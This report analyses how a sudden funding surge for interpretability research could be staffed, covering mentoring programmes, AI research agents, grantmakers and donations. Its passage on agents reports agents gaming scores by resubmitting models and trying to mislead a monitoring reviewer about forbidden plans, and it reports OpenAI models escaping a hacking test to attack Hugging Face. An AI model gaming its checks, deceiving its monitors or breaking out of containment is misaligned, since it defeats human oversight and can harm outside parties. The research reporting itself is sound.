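Following a protocol does little to turn contributors into independent researchers, just as few doctors learned to design trials by enrolling patients in RECOVERY. With little extra effort, organisers could ask every contributor to predict, before each round of results, which methods would beat the baseline and why. Making fifty such predictions in three months would be useful practice, but it would develop only one part of research taste, because someone else would have chosen the questions.

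## AI agents as a substitute for trained researchers

A funder who can't wait for people to learn interpretability could buy computing power instead and have AI agents do the research. An agent is a language model that can write and run code, search the web and keep working towards a goal for hours or days. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A human contributor does much the same work. Studies from 2026 suggest that money can already buy a lot of research this way when a program can score the results, but much less when only an expert can judge them.

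### Agents with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each kind, the agents had to find a way to train a small open model to behave better without making it less capable.

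Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then searched for methods in parallel. Each agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, ranked a few ideas and wrote up the best one as a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the results. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics card. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could build on it. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

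For each benchmark, the program worked out how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

fraction closed = (score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

The score was the geometric mean of three to five of these fractions. Fractions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give about 0.25, and a zero on any benchmark makes the score zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only one version of a problem.

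On all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems. All of them had published on at least one of the ten. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, at $150 an hour. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and each agent cost about $4 an hour. Leaving out the graphics cards, the costs were roughly

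five agents: 5 × 6.4 × $4 ≈ $130

one human idea: up to 8 × $150 = $1,200

The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts per problem, compared with about four human ideas. If the scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would typically be 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four would be one standard deviation above it.

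The other comparison is more informative about the value of experience. In 30 new runs, the agents each started from one human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Both sets of agents had read the same survey of human research, so people's past work may still have mattered a great deal. But on a well-studied problem with a good score, an experienced researcher's suggestion about where to start seems to add little.

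The agents also tended to concentrate on methods the literature favoured. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On jailbreaks, they combined safety training with editing the refusal direction that Arditi had studied in Nanda's stream. Adding agents may therefore produce more work on popular ideas, just as adding trainees produces more work on their mentors' ideas. On two problems, though, the agents changed their approach when another scored better. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders were slower to change, partly because their usual score didn't measure usefulness.

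### Agents with an open question

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on the model and on graphics cards for experiments, and in the end had six days to work. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

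One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model can fail when new data differ from its training data, so the agent had to design a detector for this. It looked for warning signs in the model's internals, which makes the work a small interpretability project.

The agent began with a literature review and proposed hypotheses much like the human authors' initial ones. It tested them one after another, dropped each when an experiment failed, and settled on a negative result 40 hours earlier than planned. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the problem to a missing folder and fixed it. A test on a second model seemed to reverse the finding until the agent found an error in the statistics. It sent drafts to AI reviewers and revised them ten times, but never got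 better than a weak rejection. It finished with two hours left and 59% of its model budget unspent.

Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, gave the paper 1 out of 6. The agent had tried six hand-designed statistics and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". The agent had made nearly the same objection in its own final review. Throughout the project, it had responded to such criticism by adding caveats rather than running a better study. The persona paper got 2 out of 6, so the agents failed on both questions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same faults appeared.

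The agents handled the engineering better than expected. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered beforehand thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents fixed all but one. The same group gave a median 30% chance that the papers would be good enough for a top conference.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research, a view it states in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Newer models might do better. But both papers had faults that don't depend on taste, such as drawing a general conclusion from a handful of tests.

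Because both studies used the same model, the difference probably comes mostly from the task. If Chen's five agents worked for the full 48 hours on a problem and tried 150 methods, each agent got a score about every hour and a half:

(5 × 48) ÷ 150 = 1.6 hours

An agent that proposes mediocre ideas can still succeed by trying many and keeping the best, if it has a way to score them. The agents in the Kirgis study had no score for whether they had answered the question, so they had to decide for themselves which evidence would settle it and when to start again. The lack of a score is also why people learn these skills slowly.

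Some interpretability tasks also come with a score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists auditing games, where the aim is to find a planted flaw, and challenges that give access to a model's internals.

Researchers have used planted flaws to check activation oracles, which are models trained to read another model's activations. *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes how Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle could detect the other model's fixation but often missed the one it had inherited. The same happened with 20 models that each had a secret word. An automated tool can therefore miss flaws it shares with the model it inspects, and the researchers found this problem only because they had planted the flaws themselves.

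### Choosing between research proposals

Even if agents can't yet choose good open questions, they might be able to pick the best from a list. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 research questions, then recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with high confidence.

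Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, even Fable 5's result is hard to tell from luck. The standard error for a model that guesses is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 5 percentage points

so such a model would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times out of 20. The models that scored near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents.

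The human figure is less impressive than it looks because the test includes only pairs on which somebody felt sure. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions, counting all levels of confidence. They had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of the online version of *TASTE* doubted that people or models had enough information to form a considered opinion. The test may be better at measuring shared first impressions than at identifying which projects would succeed.

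Fable 5 also has a specific weakness that developers may be able to fix. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the two figures are comparable, it got about

(0.60 × 92 − 0.69 × 74) ÷ 18 ≈ 23%

of the remaining pairs right, far below chance. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

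Models also seem weak at coming up with research proposals. Zhong and colleagues had experts compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they seemed to succeed. The worst AI proposals were those that resembled no human paper, so the models apparently weren't finding good ideas that people had missed.

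### Less to supervise or more to check

Agents do save senior people some time. Researchers at OpenAI used to ask colleagues for technical help on an internal channel. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that traffic there has fallen and that one team has ended its support sessions with human staff.

However, agents' work often looks finished but still contains mistakes that people have to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar problem in eight projects, mostly in biology. In one of them, agents combined 15 quality-control tools into a program that ran in 15 minutes instead of more than 15 hours. But the agents couldn't reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct, so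 much of the human effort moved from writing code to checking it.

Whether this saves an expert time depends on how often the agent succeeds:

expert hours per success = hours to check one attempt ÷ chance of success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 13% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 35% in October. If each attempt takes an hour to check, an expert would have spent 7.7 hours checking for every success in March, which is longer than doing a typical task alone, and 2.9 hours in October. If each check takes three hours, the agents still don't save time.

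Experts have much less to check when a program can score the agents' work well. Chen's agents produced 1,601 methods. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each would need 400 hours, as much time as Nanda spends in meetings with 22 pairs of trainees. Because a program ranked the methods, somebody who only wanted to use the results could concentrate on the ten winners. When the question is open, an expert has to read everything. Kirgis's team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of a few runs, partly to find out why the agents had failed.

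Agents' work needs to be checked for cheating even when it is scored. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most cases the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor can't measure how much cheating it missed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

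Honest mistakes by agents may be a bigger danger in interpretability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't. Interpretability is particularly vulnerable to such errors because some of its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

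Faster agents can also make a shortage of supervisors worse. If agents can do a share *f* of a project and do it *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which Kirgis's team applies to AI research. If agents do 80% of the work a hundred times as fast, the project takes about a fifth of the time, but if they do only half the work at that speed, it takes about half the time. Suppose a project under Nanda sped up fivefold but still needed the same 18 hours of his advice. He would have to give those hours in two and a half weeks instead of 12, or about seven hours a week for each pair instead of an hour and a half. Four pairs would need nearly 30 hours a week. The field would get more research from him only if he had that much time, or if the agents needed less advice than trainees do.

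### Fewer places to learn

The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 expected AI to take over routine experiments and make people with good ideas of their own more valuable. That would leave less work for juniors, who have usually started by running those experiments. When OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40% of their team.

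OpenAI's spending fits that preference. In October, its median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or $12,000 over a five-day week. An Anthropic fellow costs about $7,400 a week in pay and computing. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but agents have become a serious alternative to hiring another person.

Employers already turn away juniors, who then never become supervisors. Giving junior work to agents would worsen this problem and leave the field short of experienced people when their judgement is most valuable.

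There is little sign yet that safety research is shrinking. OpenAI's recorded effort on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and people moving from other work. Growth sped up after a security incident in July. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the new people were junior. Fellowships have also kept growing, and Chen and Baig both did their studies as Anthropic fellows.

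Agents could help people acquire research taste sooner. If agents cut a three-month project to three weeks, a researcher would learn whether about 17 ideas a year were good, instead of four. Trainees would still need someone to tell them when a convincing result is an illusion, and those who never look at the data themselves may not learn to spot this. But the faster feedback would give them an advantage over earlier trainees, who spent most of their time on code.

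Africa's advice to stop paying for implementation capacity therefore makes sense for a funder who wants results. A funder who wants experienced researchers may have to pay for junior positions even when agents could do the work more cheaply. The funder may also have to design those positions so that trainees make the decisions while agents run the experiments.

### Could judgement be automated soon?

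All of this assumes that human judgement will stay scarce, but it may not. Agents' success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% in seven months. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. "Led" means doing a task from start to finish under supervision.

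Training seems to improve models' research judgement a great deal. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, the system that beat experts at predicting which of two ideas would work reached 77% accuracy on its main test, while the leading models of the time, without that training, did no better than guessing. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), graduate students compared proposals from a small trained model with proposals based on published papers. The model's proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. If research taste comes partly from seeing many cases, models may have an advantage, because they can train on far more cases than any person can study.

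The trend in these numbers is hard to interpret. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. It also reports that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, though one member of the pretraining team credited an agent with important ones. Strong performance on general agent tasks also didn't carry over to *TASTE*. Progress on tasks with clear scores may therefore be a poor guide to when agents will be able to choose a research direction in interpretability, where nobody has a large record of which ideas worked.

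Still, Nanda took four years to go from newcomer to team leader, which is a long time at this pace. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before someone who joins a fellowship in summer 2027 would have even a year of experience. One of its pretraining researchers claimed to judge better than the agents which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure that this would last. OpenAI may well miss its target, and agents that are good at improving models won't necessarily be good at understanding them. A funder who pays for long training is betting on at least one of these possibilities. Relying on agents instead assumes that somebody will still be able to tell when they are wrong.

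## Could a surge after an AI incident be staffed? The cases compared

A serious AI incident could bring interpretability research more money within weeks than it usually gets in a year. The seven cases give some idea of who would be available to use it and how soon.

| Case | What money bought | How soon | Level people reached | What stayed scarce | How people judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
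| Nanda's stream | Stipends, computing and about eight places at a time | About 8 months from application | Mostly contributor | Nanda's time | Papers, later jobs |
| MATS | Up to 120 places per cohort | 4½ years to grow from 5 places | Mostly contributor | Highly rated mentors | Mentors' ratings, papers, jobs |
| Company fellowships | Pay, computing and mentoring by staff | Over 200 Anthropic fellows in under 2 years | At least contributor | Supervisors | Papers, hiring |
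| Sparse autoencoders | New variants and free tools | Most variants within 3 months; 18 months to a change of course | Mostly contributor | Early tests against baselines | Reconstruction scores, later useful tasks |
| NIH doubling | Laboratories and trainees | A few years | Mostly contributor | Independent posts | Papers, patents, drugs |
| Covid-19 | Trials, papers and vaccines | Weeks to months | Existing experts changed subject | Coordination | Checklists, patients' survival |
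| AI agents | Experiments | Hours to days | Similar to a contributor on scored tasks | Judgement and checking | Benchmarks, expert reviews |

In almost every case, money bought contributors' work fairly quickly. As far as anyone can tell, none of the training programmes turned beginners into supervisors within a year. Covid-19 research could start quickly because universities and hospitals had trained the scientists long before.

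The cases differ more in what runs out first. Nanda's time is limited, but MATS has had more would-be mentors than it could pay for, and Anthropic found mentors for 200 people once it wanted their research. Biomedicine had plenty of trainees but too few independent posts. The supply of mentors therefore depends partly on what they gain from mentoring, and some spare mentors would probably be available in the first year of a surge, especially inside companies.

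The quickest measures of quality in interpretability were often the least reliable. Reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders are an example. The field has few measures as quick and as important as RECOVERY's count of deaths, so a funder would probably get encouraging reports during the first year of a surge whether or not the work was good.

The biomedical studies cover many thousands of people, but in a field with long training and expensive laboratories. The interpretability programmes are much closer to what a funder would be paying for, but they are small and selective, and none grew because of an emergency.

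### Donations after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' share donations. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports Anthropic's estimate that about a fifth of its shares will go to public benefit.

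A $100 million gift to interpretability would be a tiny part of the founders' pledges:

$100 million ÷ $112 billion ≈ 0.09%

Outsiders don't know how much of the pledged money will go to AI safety, let alone interpretability. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also hoping for some of it, and the pledges don't appear to be legally binding.

Most of the money isn't available yet. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must fix the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead, and many must wait 60. The founders face longer limits. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that they can't sell most of their stock for a year. Financial Express' *Anthropic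 Stock Lock-Up Expiry* adds that they may transfer up to 29% after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or after 180 days if that comes sooner. That means mid-May 2027 at the latest. If the limit covers all their shares, they could transfer up to

0.29 × ($112 billion ÷ 0.80) ≈ $41 billion

at the offer price, and the rest by November 2027.

If an incident happened in early 2027, many of these donors could promise money but not give much of it yet. The delay would be frustrating in an emergency, but it would give recipients a few months to plan. The incident might also reduce what donors have to give. Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% in early trading the day after the listing, only because investors feared that insiders would sell. A disaster involving AI could push them down much further while interpretability researchers were seeking funding.

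### Who would evaluate the grants

Someone also has to decide where the money goes. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving for another funder and made the estimate in 20 minutes, with low confidence. Counting programme leaders and advisers raises the estimate to perhaps 70 to 90.

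The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of 11 funders from summer 2026, gives a sense of how much these people handle. Its figures, many of them guesses, add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Some money appears twice, because funders give to one another. If the 2026 total is roughly right, each evaluator is responsible for

$1.8 billion ÷ 60 = $30 million to $1.8 billion ÷ 30 = $60 million

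in a year. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has the most extreme ratio on the list, with $250 million expected from two staff.

Coefficient Giving offers the best evidence that funders can expand quickly without lowering their standards. Its technical AI safety team roughly tripled its staff in a year, though by late 2025 it still had only three people investigating grants. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and it reports that its impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, it had been missing good opportunities because it lacked the staff to find them. But a funder judges impact mostly by what it expects its grants to achieve. Many of the people it funded had barely started work, so its estimate is weak evidence about the quality of their research.

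Coefficient Giving has since sped up further. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and building up the field, a broader category than the technical grants above. Most grants now need approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the funder approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. It also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

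A single grant of that size would use up a $100 million surge, so a shortage of grantmakers need not delay it if the funder trusts someone to run a large organisation. But that person would then have to hire researchers and choose their projects.

Coefficient Giving still says staff time is its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its hiring post from May 2026, predicted that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year and plausibly more than $100 million. On those numbers, one to three extra people could handle the surge within a year, but they would be hard to find. According to the post, some recent graduates had done very well as grantmakers, but the team can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Interpretability has a similar shortage of supervisors.

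One reader said they could name five safety organisations, including MATS and Apollo, that could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why the money should go unspent while the funder looked for staff. The author replied that some organisations want money from other donors, some would spend extra money usefully but not well enough to meet the funder's standard, and others are waiting for someone to review them. After an incident, giving more to good organisations would be the quickest way to spend money. It would also fund more of whatever those organisations already do, which in 2024 would have meant more work on sparse autoencoders.

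All these warnings come from people with some interest in the answer. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says that much of the new money might take years to spend, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is the organisation's main funder. Spending $100 million seems more likely to be delayed by months than by years.

Grantmakers who know the subject could also tell interpretability research from projects that only use the name. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told The New Indian Express that nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". Researchers already use the word "interpretability" loosely, and they would apply it to many more projects if it brought in grants.

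### What followed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. This was close to the kind of incident that might start a surge. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the models' records for researchers to study and to provide $100 million of computing power. The computing power was for building cyber defences, according to The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’: Hugging Face CEO demands answers from OpenAI*.

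There is no clear public sign that this or any other incident in 2026 led to new funding or hiring for interpretability in particular. Some funding or hiring may have gone unannounced, since companies rarely explain why they create a job. OpenAI's safety and alignment effort grew faster after a security incident that month, but that effort covers many kinds of research.

The closest example among donors may be Coefficient Giving's support for Redwood Research. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped with an independent investigation of the attack, and Coefficient Giving staff later recommended more than $70 million for the organisation over two years. In August, the month after the attack, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across its work on technical safety, security and the growth of the field. It attributes the faster pace of funding to rapid progress in AI and the prospect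 of new donors, and doesn't mention the attack as a reason.

Other money for this kind of research was already coming. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deception by AI models, with a May deadline. The UK AI Security Institute had announced the first 60 grants of its £27 million Alignment Project. In the autumn, the company Mace AI funded one doctoral student to work on interpretability and safety, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*.

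An incident may therefore do little for interpretability unless people think looking inside the model would have prevented it. After a hack, the obvious needs are better security and containment. The case for interpretability would be much stronger if a model had deceived its developers for months.

### How fast mentors can multiply

A simple model shows how long training takes to relieve a shortage of mentors. Suppose a field has 50 mentors who each take *k* = 4 trainees a year, and a share *s* = 10% of trainees become supervisors after *d* = 2 years. Everyone who becomes a supervisor starts mentoring, and nobody leaves. Then

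mentors this year = mentors last year + *k* × *s* × (mentors *d* years ago)

| Year | Mentors | Trainees | New mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 280 | 20 |
| 4 | 90 | 360 | 20 |
| 5 | 118 | 472 | 28 |

The original 50 mentors produce 20 new ones a year from the third year onwards. The number of mentors grows faster from the fifth year because the new mentors' trainees start to become mentors themselves.

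These assumptions are informed guesses. Four trainees a year is close to the current rate at MATS. The 10% matches the share of MATS's older alumni who had founded an organisation or team, though only 6% of Nanda's trainees led teams by 2025. Two years is optimistic, since Nanda took about four. The number of people able to mentor in interpretability is also uncertain. The next table changes the assumptions one at a time, then two together.

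| Change | Mentors in year 3 | Mentors in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 118 |
| 100 mentors at the start | 140 | 236 |
| 8 trainees per mentor | 90 | 202 |
| 2 trainees per mentor | 60 | 82 |
| 20% become supervisors | 90 | 202 |
| 5% become supervisors | 60 | 82 |
| 1 year's delay | 98 | 192 |
| 4 years' delay | 50 | 70 |
| 10% of mentors stop each year | 60 | 89 |
| 6% become supervisors, after 4 years | 50 | 62 |

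With the original assumptions, the number of mentors eventually grows by about 31% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. If only 6% become supervisors and it takes them four years, growth is about 16% a year and doubling takes nearly five years. Under either set of assumptions, no new mentors are added in the two years after an incident.

Doubling the number of trainees looks as good as doubling the share who become supervisors, but only if the extra trainees get equally good mentoring. Suppose each trainee has two hours a week with a mentor for 30 weeks, about as long as the average MATS fellow stays. Each mentor then spends

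4 trainees × 2 hours × 30 weeks = 240 hours a year

or six full working weeks. With eight trainees it is 480 hours, or 12 weeks, which few people who also run research projects could manage.

Mentors could instead keep to 240 hours and see each trainee for one hour a week. If this cut the share who later supervise from 10% to 5%, the field would gain more contributors but no more supervisors than before. The extra 200 trainees would cost $16 million a year, at about $80,000 each. The evidence on whether good mentors can handle large groups is mixed, so a funder who doubles a programme should at least check whether its alumni still choose their own problems.

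### An invented incident and $100 million

Suppose a company discovers that one of its models has been hiding faults in the code it writes for customers, and that the usual tests missed this for months. Donors conclude that somebody should have looked inside the model, and they immediately provide $100 million for interpretability.

The money could support something like the following. The headcounts are assumptions, and the costs are roughly based on 2026 figures for fellowships, residencies and OpenAI's use of agents.

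| Use | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected experts | 20 people at $500,000 each, including computing | $10 million |
| Agents | 10 of those experts use them as much as OpenAI's median researcher | $6 million |
| Shared projects | 60 contributors at $100,000 each | $6 million |
| New fellows | 100 extra a year at $80,000 each | $8 million |
| Total | | $30 million |

The fellows couldn't start at once, so even if everyone else began on the first day, the funder would spend only

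($30 million − $8 million) ÷ 4 = $5.5 million

in the first three months. Spending would reach about $28 million by the end of the first year and $88 million by the end of the third. The field could use the money over three years, but a funder who tried to spend all of it in one would have to accept much weaker projects or pay the same people more.

**Within three months**, people who already study language models would have to do most of the useful work. They might come from teams that evaluate models for dangerous abilities, or from research on AI control, which develops ways to keep models safe even if they have bad aims. Researchers from more distant fields could start too, but those new to AI safety may need six months or more to learn the subject. Hiring from another interpretability team would speed up one project but slow down another.

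These experts would need the faulty model and the records of what it did, and a donor can't buy those if the company refuses to share them. Delangue had to ask OpenAI publicly for the records of an attack on his own company. Without access, researchers could plant similar faults in an open model and see which methods find them, though those methods may fail on the company's model.

A shared project could begin in the same period. If designing the protocol takes 500 hours of expert time, five experts working half-time would need about five weeks. They wouldn't have trouble finding contributors, since MATS turned away about 2,000 applicants in summer 2026 alone and many bootcamp graduates are looking for their first project. A protocol starts to save expert time, compared with mentoring each pair separately, at about 30 pairs, or 60 people.

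Agents could start on the first day, so the limit would be how fast people could check their work. Suppose the ten experts who use them each spend ten hours a week checking. Using OpenAI's October success rate on tasks that take a person four to eight hours, they would end up with about 35 successful results a week if each check took one hour:

100 hours ÷ (1 hour ÷ 0.35) = 35

If each check took three hours, they would get about 12. This would still be very useful for well-defined jobs, such as running the same methods on many planted faults, but much less useful for deciding what the original fault implies about other models.

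**Within a year**, the first new fellows could be working as contributors. Existing programmes could add places to their next cohort, which would be faster than starting a new programme. OpenAI's fellowship began five months after the company announced it, and the Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to make its first 60 awards. If 50 mentors shared 100 extra fellows, each would take on two more and spend 120 more hours a year mentoring, on the assumptions above. If the mentors refused, the programmes would need 25 more. Some could be people MATS has turned down as interpretability mentors, though they may be less good than those it accepted.

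Some redirected experts might also be ready to mentor by then. If half of the 20 were ready, the field would have ten more mentors at the start of the second year, for about $10 million. The 100 fellows would supply ten more in the third year for $8 million, but only on the optimistic assumptions. The figure of half for the experts is also a guess, but an expert who already knows how to supervise research has less to learn than a beginner, so residencies look like the better way to get more mentors soon.

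**Within three years**, a funder could see whether the surge had produced anyone who can direct research. The first year's fellows would include about ten supervisors if 10% could direct research after two years, and none if it took them four. The money would be nearly gone by then. Unless another funder had taken over, newly independent researchers would be looking for jobs as openings disappeared, much as young biomedical scientists were after 2003.

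### Signs of weak or duplicated work

The funder would need different warning signs for each kind of staffing, because each tends to go wrong in its own way.

The risk with redirected experts is that they relabel their existing work as interpretability. A specialist in testing software, for example, might apply for an interpretability grant and carry on testing software. This would probably be common, since Myers found that biomedical scientists mostly apply for grants close to their existing work. A reviewer can compare the proposal with the applicant's last few papers and ask what the applicant would do differently because they can see inside the model. If the answer is nothing, the grant should come from another budget.

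Shared projects can fail because every team repeats the same test. An early sign is that new results stop changing anyone's estimate. If the first three teams find that a probe detects planted faults about 80% of the time, and the next ten report 79% to 81% on the same model, most of those ten should have tested a different model or a different kind of fault. Another sign is that benchmark scores keep rising while the methods get no better at finding faults the organisers kept out of the benchmark.

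Agents would probably produce many reports that look finished but that nobody has read closely. The funder could have experts pick 20 at random each month and repeat each report's central experiment on a second model. If five of the 20 results did not hold up on the second model, the true failure rate would probably be between 10% and 50%, which is bad enough to justify slowing down. Reports that respond to every criticism with another caveat, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, are also a warning sign.

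With new fellows, the funder should look at who chose the research problems. It is a bad sign if most of a cohort's projects are small variations on one method, or if fellows begin a second fellowship with another project from a mentor's list. Neither would show up in publication counts.

A public list of planned experiments would catch some duplication before it happened. Before starting, each team could post a few lines giving its question, model, baseline and expected result. Teams could still replicate each other's work deliberately and label it as replication. Such a list would have helped the teams that were reviewing the evidence on masks in 2020 without knowing about one another. The main drawback is that researchers who fear losing credit may post vague descriptions, or none, so the funder might have to make posting a condition of the grant.

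### Preparing before the money arrives

Some of the delay in the first three months is avoidable. Before an incident, a funder could write and test protocols, arrange access to models, and keep a reserve of trained people who have other jobs.

A reserve might have 60 people who have finished a bootcamp or fellowship. They would need regular practice, because someone who learned interpretability in 2024 and then left would know a lot about sparse autoencoders and little about what replaced them. Two paid weeks a year of replicating recent results would keep them reasonably up to date. A rough budget for the first year is

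reserve: 60 people × 2 weeks × $2,000 = $240,000

protocols: 500 hours × $250 = $125,000

two coordinators: $400,000

for a total of $765,000. If preparation saved a tenth of a later $100 million from being wasted, it would be worth paying for when the chance of such a surge is more than

$765,000 ÷ $10 million ≈ 8% a year

If it saved only 2%, the chance would have to be almost 40%. A chance that high is harder to justify, particularly since incidents so far don't seem to have brought much money to interpretability. But some of the spending is useful even if no surge comes, because the reserve would produce about 120 weeks of replication a year, and researchers can use a good protocol at any time.

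Reservists may also be unavailable when called. A good programmer with a full-time job might be happy to spend two weeks a year on replications but unwilling to leave that job for a year, and their employer might need them most after an AI incident. The funder could ask for commitments in advance, but should expect only some people to keep them.

Preparing a way to spend the money may be even cheaper. Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project went through the existing selection process, so it paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. A funder of interpretability could likewise keep a ranked list of good proposals it can't yet afford. The list would need fresh reviews every few months and would contain few projects designed for the incident, but it would let some researchers start within weeks.

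GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, is preparing for AI donors. It spent months looking for obstacles to its growth and, as KSL reports, raised investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones. In interpretability, the equivalent obstacle may be access to models. A company could agree in advance to let named outside researchers study a model and its records after an incident, under fixed rules on secrecy. This would require little more than lawyers' time, but companies might resist because the researchers could reveal something embarrassing or useful to competitors.

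Multi-year grants are a much larger commitment. Coefficient Giving is already expanding the organisations it supports, partly because it expects other donors to arrive and thinks organisations need time to hire and plan. It argues that money now is worth more to them than money in two years. This makes a lot of sense for interpretability because supervisors take so long to train. Even in the optimistic version of the model above, a mentor has to start training in 2027 to be ready in 2029.

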